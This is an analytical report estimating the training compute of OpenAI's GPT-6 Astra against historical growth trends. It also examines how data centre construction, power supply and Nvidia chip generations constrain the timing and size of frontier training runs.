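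Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so at least part of the training took place after that. A run lasting three to six months fits these dates. Three months is close to GPT-4's reported 90 to 100 days.

### Bounds on Astra's compute

OpenAI has not disclosed the total, so the calculation below estimates it from assumptions. It assumes 30-day months and exactly 100,000 chips, each rated at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit numbers. The low end of each range assumes 30 percent utilisation and the high end 40 percent.

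| Training time | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 5.8e26 to 7.8e26 FLOP (28 to 37 times GPT-4) | 1.2e27 to 1.6e27 FLOP (56 to 74 times) |
| Six months | 1.2e27 to 1.6e27 FLOP (56 to 74 times) | 2.3e27 to 3.1e27 FLOP (111 to 148 times) |

Hardware alone can explain the lowest figures. At 16 bits, 100,000 Blackwell chips have about 32 times the rated speed of GPT-4's reported cluster, so a run of the same length and utilisation would use about 32 times the compute. A larger multiple would require a longer run, better utilisation, 8-bit numbers or more chips than the round figure OpenAI gave.

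If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 270 times GPT-4's compute, or 5.6e27 FLOP, by Astra's release. Every estimate in the table is below that, which puts Astra between four and seventeen months behind the trend. Growth of fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, would have given about 124 times GPT-4's compute, which Astra reached only if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic for most of six months. The highest estimates are probably too high, because developers who train in 8 bits usually keep part of the calculation at higher precision.

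"More than 100,000" has no upper limit, so the shortfall could be smaller than this. OpenAI would have needed about 181,000 chips to reach the trend under the most favourable assumptions in the table, and about 410,000 with three months of 8-bit training at 35 percent utilisation. A company announcing its largest run would probably not describe either number as "more than 100,000", and Huang's figure is also evidence that the total was close to 100,000.

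The table does not rule out that Astra was trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e27 FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips would reach that total in about 139 days using 8-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers, they would take 278 days, which is hard to fit between the known dates. A multiple between 30 and 75 needs fewer favourable assumptions.

It is unclear whether the 100,000-chip figure covers only pretraining or everything that went into the model. When Stratechery asked whether Astra was a newly pretrained model, Brockman declined to discuss the details but said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". In its announcement, OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The reports by Axios and by Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* mention only training in general. The safest reading is that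 the bounds cover all training on the cluster and that pretraining alone used less compute.

If reinforcement learning took up much of the time, the total would be lower too. In reinforcement learning the model writes out its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. If utilisation in this stage is a third of its level in pretraining, and each stage takes half of the run, the total falls by a third and the range for Astra becomes roughly 19 to 99 times GPT-4's compute. At the bottom of this range Astra would have used slightly less compute than Grok 4, so even the overall record is likely rather than certain. OpenAI claimed only that the run was its own largest.

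Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. The first OpenAI model to reach that level may have been Astra, the next numbered model, which came out a year after GPT-5.

### Whether compute still grows fivefold a year

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows fivefold growth a year since 2020. Epoch's other measurements of training compute mostly give lower rates. They cover different models and periods, and some of the difference comes from choices in the analysis.

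The main estimates come from the 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI's breakdown of growth into chips, speed and time, and Epoch AI's longer series, which starts in 2010. The last three rows are calculated from the record runs above.

| Models covered | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models at each date | since 2020 | 5x (90% range 4 to 6) |
| Ten largest models of any kind, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (90% range 3.6 to 4.9) |
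| Ten largest models of any kind, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (90% range 2.8 to 4.1) |
| Frontier models in the breakdown | since 2018 | 4.2x (80% range 3.7 to 4.6) |
| Notable models of any size | since 2010 | 4.4x |
| Record, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | May 2020 to July 2025 | 4.2x |
| Record, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 3.9x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | March 2023 to September 2026 | 2.6x to 4.2x |

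DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go, using enormous amounts of compute on simulated games. Epoch AI leaves them out of its preferred estimate because they don't resemble other systems of the time. Including these two models raises the starting level and lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold, a change almost as large as the gap between the estimates in the dispute over whether growth has slowed.

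The measured growth rate is higher for language models partly because they began well below the frontier of AI as a whole. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute for the largest language models grew about tenfold a year if a single rate is fitted to the whole period from 2017. If the fit allows for a break around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the frontier, growth after the break was fivefold a year. The 90 percent range for the date of the break runs from April 2019 to December 2021, so a series that starts in 2020 may include some of the catching-up, which would raise its average above the growth rate since then.

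The fivefold average can also hold while the record grows more slowly. By Epoch AI's estimates, every other developer was far behind xAI when it released Grok-3. As the others release models of similar size, the average of the five largest rises even though the record stays the same. A trend line through those models would accurately show the group's continued growth but would be a poor guide to the date of the next record. Missing estimates make this worse, because a model enters the top five only if someone has estimated its compute.

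Since GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training run has grown at a rate closer to fourfold a year than fivefold. Grok 4 fits the fourfold rate if Epoch AI's estimate is right, but Astra fits it only if its compute is near the top of its estimated range. If Astra is in the middle of that range, at about 65 times GPT-4's compute, the record has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That would be a real slowdown, but it rests on one undisclosed run, and a larger model from Google, Anthropic or xAI could change the result as suddenly as Grok-3 did.

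Training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, which is possible only if developers use a larger share of the supply or run the chips for longer. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, growth in their compute would depend more directly on chip production.

Huang has said that 400,000 GPUs are coming next. A run with four times as many chips as Astra's, and the same assumptions otherwise, would use between about 110 and 590 times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth reaches 590 times in March 2027, so even on the most favourable assumptions OpenAI would have to release the resulting model by then to be back on the trend. On middling assumptions the run would use about 260 times GPT-4's compute, a level the trend had already reached when Astra came out.

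## Building and powering a training site

Training one model on the 400,000 GPUs that Huang described would take more than a gigawatt of power. Nobody can rent that much in one place at short notice, so a developer has to commit to a site months or years before the run starts. The size of a run therefore depends on what the company decided a year or two earlier. Record runs can still follow each other closely, because a company can start building its next site before it finishes the last one.

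### The stages of a build

| Stage | Can go on during | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Fundraising | Local, state and sometimes federal approval |
| Power contract and substation | Permitting and construction | The utility's studies, transformers |
| Building | Work on the power supply | Land and building permits |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Construction of other buildings | The structure, equipment deliveries |
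| Chip installation | Fitting out of other halls | Power and cooling in that hall, chip deliveries |
| Network testing | Installation of later racks | Racks with power and cabling |
| First large run | Construction of later buildings | Enough tested chips on one network |

Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, as Epoch AI points out in an article on lead times. They can also put up the building while the utility works on the power supply, so the slower of the two decides when the chips can run. As a rough formula,

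time to a released model = the longer of (power supply, building) + installation and testing + training and release

A training site needs both finished buildings and power, so speeding up whichever will be ready first does not let training start sooner. Because large campuses open one building at a time, a training run can begin in the first buildings while the others are still under construction.

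The same article estimates lead times of one to two years for a typical data centre, one to three for a very large one, and two to three for a very large power plant. A developer that needs a new power plant may therefore wait longer for electricity than for buildings. The article's claim that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time rests on estimates like these.

### How Epoch AI measures build times

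Companies rarely announce the exact day a cluster starts running. Some use "operational" to mean that a site has started drawing power, and others to mean that its chips have come online. Epoch AI therefore reconstructs the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using free low-resolution images to see when builders clear the land and put on roofs, and sharper commercial images to see the cooling equipment outside the buildings. From the type, number and size of the fans, Epoch AI estimates how much heat a building can get rid of, and from that its IT power, the power its computers can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in the permit. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power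 each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server.

By default, Epoch AI estimates that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits until it sees evidence of both.

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on equipment specifications, its cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. A factor of 1.4 matters little for a tenfold jump because it equals about two and a half months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

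The dates have no such margin, and they can change. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four working buildings at Abilene, OpenAI's main site in Texas. Epoch AI now dates the opening of the third and fourth to about 23 May, because Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operating there, enough for two buildings.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a wider range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Two years is a reasonable round number for that range, but the range consisted of projections, since no AI site had reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI published it in November 2025.

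Two of those projections have since slipped by about four months. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area, to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, and Abilene to pass it in July. Its later timelines imply mid-June for Colossus 2 and the start of November for Abilene.

### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe, a data centre developer, built the Abilene campus. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

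| Date | Event | H100-equivalents in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open (estimate) | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle confirms delivery of Buildings 5 and 6 | 764,000 |
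| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open (estimate) | 1,019,000 |

Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to operation, with about the last three months spent installing its roughly 50,000 chips. The site had half a million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and reached a million only after 29 months, if the estimate for the last two buildings is right.

Epoch AI extrapolated that estimate from Building 3. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that it would also need seven months to open. Seven months fits an April opening for Building 3, but Epoch AI now gives late May as the opening date. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would then open in late November.

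Power did not delay the first two buildings, because an existing substation had enough capacity for both. It was built in 2022, two years before the land was cleared, and expanded in 2024. Crusoe was also installing gas turbines on the site, and a larger, one-gigawatt substation was nearly complete in January 2026.

The date of a public announcement is an unreliable starting point for measuring build time, because construction may already be under way. OpenAI announced Stargate, its programme of data centre construction, in January 2025, nearly eight months after work at Abilene had begun. Build times measured from land clearing are still shorter than full lead times, because someone had to choose the site and agree to fund it first.

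OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene and released it within 23 months of the land being cleared. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called it the company's latest model on 29 April 2026. Until late May the site had only two working buildings, with about 100,000 chips, close to the number OpenAI gave for Astra. OpenAI may therefore have used nearly all of Abilene for the Astra run, and a larger run there would have had to wait for more buildings. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was short of chips, because it could also use part of Microsoft's Atlanta site, which was larger at the time.

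### Colossus

xAI built its first Memphis cluster, Colossus, much faster. The company says the first phase took 122 days and doubling it took 92 more, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September. That is 131 days, close enough to xAI's figure. It dates the doubled cluster to 17 February 2025, however, 168 days after the first phase, so the 92 days may not cover everything needed to put the new chips to work.

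Tom's Hardware reports that it took 19 days to make the cluster operational. This can only describe the last stage, because work on the building started in April and Musk switched the cluster on in July.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI had been told that the build would take two years. It saved time by putting the chips in a vacant Electrolux factory and using portable gas generators to cover a power shortfall. The site had only 8 MW of power in July 2024, and its substation could supply 50 MW at most, according to Lockwood. The first 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW.

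The site did not get full grid power until 1 May 2025, when a new substation began delivering 150 MW, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The building was ready in about four months and the grid connection in twelve, so the generators let xAI run the full cluster about eight months sooner.

Data centre companies routinely reused closed factories. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how they spent two decades taking over the power connections of mills and car plants. The newest sites are so much larger that companies are building them from scratch.

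xAI repeated much of the approach at Colossus 2, where it again started with an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 MW, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed about 15. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the six-month mark matches the installation of enough cooling for 200 MW. The first 110,000 chips came online in October 2025, nearly eight months after the land clearing. Even so, xAI was about twice as fast as the builders of Abilene.

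The table compares the three sites, counting months from the first visible work.

| Site | Work began | First 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | One million | First known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 4 months | Not planned | Grok-3, released after 10 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months (estimate) | GPT-5.5, released by month 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | Under 16 months | Grok 5, still in training after nearly 15 months |

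The entry for Grok 5 comes from Willison (2026), who quotes a stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At Colossus 1 and Abilene, five to seven months passed between the first large cluster and the release of a model. The finished Abilene campus will hold about 400,000 chips, the number Huang said was coming next. If all of them are ready in November 2026 and the same delay applies, a model trained on the whole campus would come out between April and June 2027.

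These dates also help explain the gap after GPT-4. Work on Colossus and Abilene began more than a year after GPT-4's release. Before Colossus opened, the largest site in Epoch AI's database of data centres was Google's at Papillion, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, just about enough for a tenfold run of GPT-4's length. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so it may have missed an older site of similar size. Still, until the second half of 2024, most developers probably had no single site large enough to do a tenfold run in about three months.

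### Delays and changed plans

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is behind schedule. Builders stopped work on its second phase in January 2025, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the site would take longer than planned. In November 2025, Epoch AI still expected the first phase to open in March 2026 and the whole site, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, by September 2027. The first phase opened around mid-April 2026 with about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

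The full site has probably been delayed much further. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Wisconsin would have about 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027. It expected other sites, with 2 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, to be the largest from October 2027 to January 2028. A finished Fairwater would be larger than any of them, so Epoch AI evidently no longer expects it to be finished by then.

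Plans change for commercial reasons too. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next door. Five of the other six US Stargate sites are projected to be finished in late 2028, about three years after work on them began, though some of their first buildings should be ready much sooner. Opposition can also stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, which already has a small Stargate site, has banned new data centres.

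Announced projects are an even worse guide to what will open. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts, counted nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, that were scheduled to open in 2026. It now expects about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts, to open that year.

### How much power a cluster needs

A "million-chip cluster" can mean a million actual chips or a million H100-equivalents, and the two differ in power by a factor of about 2.5. The figures below are calculated from Epoch AI's data on Colossus 1 and Abilene. Each Abilene building has about 50,000 Blackwell chips, 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power.

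| Cluster | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | 150 to 195 MW |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 206 MW | 294 MW |
| 1 million H100-equivalents, using Blackwell chips | about 810 MW | about 1.2 gigawatts |
| 1 million Blackwell chips | 2.1 gigawatts | 2.9 gigawatts |

For the H100 cluster, the upper figure uses Epoch AI's default allowance for overheads. The lower figure is the local utility's estimate for Colossus, which Fortune (2024) reported. Six sources give figures from 139 to 190 MW for the facility power of an Abilene building, so the other rows are uncertain too.

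According to Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, GPT-4's training reportedly took 30 MW. A cluster of the size OpenAI reported for Astra needs about 294 MW, roughly ten times as much. A utility can often supply 30 MW from its existing network, but 300 MW is the load of a large factory.

Chips are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to stop power demand from growing. *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, which implies that computation per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power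 capacity, 2026* in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power.

### Waiting for the grid

A large site usually needs a new substation, and sometimes new transmission lines. The grid operator has to study how the extra load would affect the rest of the network before it agrees to connect the site. According to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*, some large customers of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, face waits of more than eight years. In Texas, the queue of large customers has almost quadrupled in a year to about 226 gigawatts, about 77 percent of it for data centres.

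The Texas queue greatly overstates how much will be built. The data centres in it total about 174 gigawatts, while Epoch AI expects all US AI data centres to need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Bye notes that developers often seek permits for several sites because they expect some to be refused, and the same habit would make a grid queue longer. But a project that will never open can still delay the others if the grid operator has to study it.

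A site that gets through the queue still needs transformers to convert power from the transmission line to a voltage the buildings can use. Data Center Frontier gives a typical wait of 80 to 120 weeks for a large transformer, and three to four years for some of the biggest. Even 80 weeks is longer than it took to open the first building at Abilene, so builders have to order transformers very early, perhaps before they have all their permits. New transmission lines typically take around ten years, according to Bye, so large sites have to be near existing lines or power plants.

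Developers usually get around the queue by generating power on site with natural gas. At least three of the seven Stargate sites do this or plan to. Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their data centres, according to Latitude Media. PJM has also introduced faster approval for projects that bring their own generation, and lets others connect early if they agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

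How much time gas saves depends on the equipment. xAI had portable generators running within months, but a large permanent plant can take as long to build as the data centre, or longer. Bye cites a minimum of three years for a gas plant with carbon capture, and five years for a 3.6-gigawatt plant in Florida, which was unusually fast for its size. She wrote in early 2025 that modular turbines were readily available, but they may be harder to get now that many more sites want them. Large gas plants also need transformers to feed power into the site's network, so the transformer shortage affects them too.

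xAI clearly expects to keep using mobile units. The Decoder reports that it plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones. The approach carries legal risk. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI for running nearly 30 turbines near Memphis without permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had broken the law. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

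A gas plant is expensive, but delaying a data centre can cost more. Bye cites an estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could run a one-gigawatt data centre, about 12 percent of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centre. In an example from Data Center Frontier, a 60 MW AI facility earns an annual return of 17.1 percent if it opens on time, 12.6 percent if it opens three months late, and 8.8 percent if it opens six months late. If those figures are even roughly typical, it makes sense to pay for a gas plant whenever it saves six months.

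### One site or several

Chips depend on each other much more during training than during inference. In each step, different groups of chips process different batches of text and calculate how the parameters should change. They have to combine these changes before the next step begins, so one slow connection can delay the whole cluster. When a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it also have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step.

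A signal in optical fibre takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel 2,500 kilometres. That would be far too slow for the exchanges within a step, so each site needs at least one complete copy of the model. Combining the corrections once per step is more practical but requires a very fast connection. If two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes at every step, which takes 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits a second. If the calculations take 5 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange, the chips are idle about a quarter of the time. Engineers can reduce this loss by sending some corrections while the chips are still calculating others. They can also combine corrections less often, though the model may then learn less from the same compute.

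Bye writes that data centres up to about 20 miles apart can work together as one cluster, so one "site" can include several buildings. According to Epoch AI, spreading a run over longer distances adds points of failure to the network and probably raises construction costs because each location needs its own approvals. But splitting a run lets a developer use spare power wherever it finds some instead of waiting for a single huge power connection.

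Reinforcement learning is easier to spread beyond a single site. Other sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks and send back the text. They occasionally need an updated copy of the model, but they don't have to exchange corrections at every step. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, the largest single site may matter less.

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected most developers to keep training at single sites for the next two years. It calculated that the largest run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by then and that Fairwater alone would have twice as many. Without a finished Fairwater, the margin is much smaller. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest site would have 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and 3.5 million from mid-November, when it expected a site at Cedar Rapids to reach that size. If Cedar Rapids is late,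 a developer could still do the same run on 2 million by training for 25% longer. Site size alone is therefore unlikely to force developers to split their largest runs across sites before 2028, though a shortage of power in one place might.

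## Chip generations and the best time to start a run

The best AI chips on sale change every year or two. Most developers outside Google train on Nvidia chips, which come in named generations: Ampere, whose main training chip is the A100, then Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) and Rubin. A developer planning a large run has to decide whether to start on the generation it can get now or wait for the next one.

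### From launch to the first large run

| Chip | Launched | Selling in volume | 16-bit speed, FLOP per second | Chips joined directly | Their combined memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | around 2021 | 3.12e14 | 8 | up to 0.64 terabytes |
| H100 | March 2022 | second quarter of 2023 | 9.89e14 | 8 | 0.64 terabytes |
| GB200 | March 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.5e15 | 72 | about 13 terabytes |
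| GB300 | March 2025 | second quarter of 2025 | 2.5e15 | 72 | about 20 terabytes |
| Rubin | January 2026 | second half of 2026 (planned) | about 4e15 | 72 | about 20 terabytes |

For the H100, GB200 and GB300, "selling in volume" means the first quarter in which sales passed $4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. "Joined directly" means Nvidia's fastest links connect the chips, so they can work almost as one machine. A rack of H100s usually contains several separate groups of eight, while a GB200 rack is a single group of 72.

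The largest runs on each chip generation came about two years after its launch. GPT-4's run ended around August 2022, so it must have started about 24 months after Nvidia launched the A100. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s and released it in July 2024. But the first known site with 100,000 H100s, xAI's Colossus, opened in September 2024, 29 months after the H100's launch. The Abilene site had 50,000 GB200 chips 18 months after the GB200's launch and 100,000 after 21 months. Nvidia says OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mix of Hopper and GB200 systems, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, on GB200 systems.

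The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and the GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Speed rose eightfold in almost four years, so new chips alone would not have produced a tenfold jump in that time.

Nvidia's own comparisons show much larger gains. The investment firm BOND reproduces an Nvidia chart comparing data centres that cost $1 billion each. The Ampere version has 28,000 chips and a total speed of 1.7e19 FLOP per second, the Hopper version 16,000 chips and 6.3e19, and the Blackwell version 11,000 chips and 2.2e20. Each Blackwell chip would therefore run at 2e16 FLOP per second, eight times its 16-bit speed. Nvidia evidently used a shorter number format for each new generation, which may be fair for inference but greatly overstates the gain for training.

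Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and can train on them before it offers them to customers. It introduced the TPU v4 in May 2021 and used it for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced 31 months later. It announced the v6e in May 2024 and seven months later released Gemini 2.0, which it says it trained on that chip. The second lag is far shorter than any of Nvidia's, but the announcement date is a poor starting point for measuring it because Google is both the seller and the main user. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

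Amazon's Trainium2 took about as long as Nvidia's chips to go from announcement to a large cluster. Amazon announced it in November 2023 and opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of the chips, built for Anthropic, in October 2025.

### Why the gains come in bursts

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

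The price of a given chip falls slowly. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A buyer who waits therefore gains little until the next generation arrives, and then gains a lot at once. Blackwell's share of spending, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 percent in the fourth, 60 percent by mid-2025 and 79 percent by the end of that year.

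The H100's higher price also offset much of its speed advantage. In early 2023 it was 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar, which means it cost about two and a half times as much. A tenfold jump over GPT-4 in a run of the same length would therefore have required about eight times the spending on chips. Money was an obstacle to such a run in 2023, even for a developer that could get the chips.

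Two features of Epoch AI's measure affect the size of the burst. The average includes the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China because of US export controls. Leaving it out raises the figure for the second quarter of 2024 by about 8 percent, so the trend for American developers was a little less flat than the average shows. The measure also counts each chip's speed in the number format in which it runs fastest. This gives a GB300 about a third more speed per dollar than a GB200, but the advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and the two chips are about equally fast in 16-bit training.

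### The shortages of 2023 and 2024

For most of 2023, developers could not buy as many H100s as they wanted. That May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would be better if fewer people used its product.

H100s were in short supply in early 2023. At about $30,000 per chip, Epoch AI's sales figures amount to roughly 60,000 H100s sold worldwide in the first quarter and roughly 150,000 in the second. A run as long as GPT-4's with ten times the compute takes about 79,000 H100s, which is more than were sold in the first quarter and over a third of those sold in the first half of the year.

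Supply then grew quickly. The computing capacity sold each quarter rose at a rate of about sixfold a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.5-fold a year since. Buyers received more than 400,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023. UBS analysts estimated in February 2024 that the wait for a new order had fallen to three or four months, from eight to eleven months in late 2023. The shortage is therefore a good explanation for why nobody started a tenfold run in 2023, but it doesn't explain most of 2024, when the lack of a large enough site was probably the bigger obstacle.

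Nvidia launched Blackwell in March 2024, and in early August news outlets reported that a design flaw would delay it by three months or more. On 28 August, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the chip's production mask, the template for printing its circuits, so that more of the chips would work. It still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell sales in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $7.7 billion in GB200 sales for the last quarter of 2024 suggests that the delay did not last much longer than reported.

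Getting the racks to run reliably took more time. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) still described the GB200 as unreliable in August 2025, nearly a year after volume sales began. One source of downtime was the backplane, the wiring that joins the 72 chips. During training, such a fault in one rack can hold up the whole run.

The design flaw accounts for perhaps three of the 18 months between Blackwell's launch and the opening of Abilene's first building. Without it, the chips might have arrived before the building was ready.

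### Why memory per rack matters

A developer can sometimes train a model that it can't yet run at a reasonable speed or price. During pretraining, a cluster processes millions of tokens at once. The developer can spread the model's layers over many servers and keep them all busy with different batches of text, so a small delay between servers slows training only a little.

A model has to finish each token of an answer before it can start the next. If its parameters are spread over many servers, producing each token requires sending data over the slower network between them, and the delays add up over thousands of tokens. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other seven chips in its server, but typically only about 50 with chips in other servers. The chips also have to store working data for every conversation in progress, which can take as much memory as the model itself.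 A model that fits in one group of directly joined chips avoids most of the network delays.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model must write many long attempts at each task before the developer can adjust it. This stage may be too slow to be worth doing for a large model on old machines.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware in online forums, argues that this is what happened to GPT-4.5. He assumes that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100s for three months, giving around 5e26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers. He also assumes that the model uses one eighth of its parameters for each token, and that the best design at this size trains on about 120 tokens per active parameter. With N active parameters, the formula of six operations per parameter per token gives

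6 × N × 120N = 5e26, so N ≈ 830 billion

The whole model would then have nearly 7 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill eleven H100 servers, but only about half of a GB200 rack. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, seven months before Abilene's first building opened. According to Nesov, OpenAI had designed the model for machines it did not yet have in large numbers, so it served the model slowly and expensively on older ones and could not give it much reinforcement learning.

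The size is a guess, and some of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. They imply a training set of 100 trillion tokens, almost eight times what GPT-4 reportedly used. But the argument also holds for a much smaller model. Fortune reported outside estimates of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters, and a model that large would still fill seven or eight H100 servers.

Prices fit the argument too. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports a price of $30 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI serves on Blackwell racks. Nesov thinks the two models are about the same size. If he is right, much of the price difference probably comes from the hardware, though OpenAI's profit margins and better software must also contribute.

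Nvidia's figures for the improvement are less useful. In April 2026, Nvidia said GB200 racks had 35 times lower cost per token and 50 times more output per megawatt than the previous generation. It has also given the same two numbers as upper limits for GB300 racks compared with Hopper. The two systems differ in inference speed, so they can't both typically be 35 times cheaper to run than Hopper. These figures are best treated as results from favourable cases.

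Memory limited some developers more than others. Google's TPUs connect directly in groups of hundreds or thousands, and Amazon sells Trainium2 in groups of 64 with about 6 terabytes of memory in total. Google and Anthropic could therefore serve very large models before OpenAI could, if they chose to train them.

### What GPT-5.5 was "trained" on

The difference between pretraining and post-training hardware led to a dispute in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described the model as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" GB200 and GB300 racks. Nvidia called GPT-5.5 the product of the first GB200 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, which the two companies had set up together and which had completed several large training runs.

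A day after the release, Kan and colleagues objected in SemiAnalysis that the "training" on this cluster was only reinforcement learning. They described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first larger pretraining run since GPT-4.5, but denied that pretraining had used 100,000 Blackwell chips. *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing*, from the news digest Signal Hub, attributes to Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, the claim that OpenAI pretrained the model on Hopper chips.

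OpenAI's wording is compatible with both accounts, because post-training is training. So is its later statement that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

The construction dates make pretraining on all 100,000 chips at Abilene unlikely. The site reached that number on 24 December 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026. A three-month pretraining run starting then would have left one month for reinforcement learning, safety testing and trials with outside users. OpenAI could have started earlier on the first building alone. Its 50,000 chips, running for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, would have delivered about 3.4e26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. 100,000 H100s would deliver almost exactly the same amount in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, so pretraining on either generation was possible.

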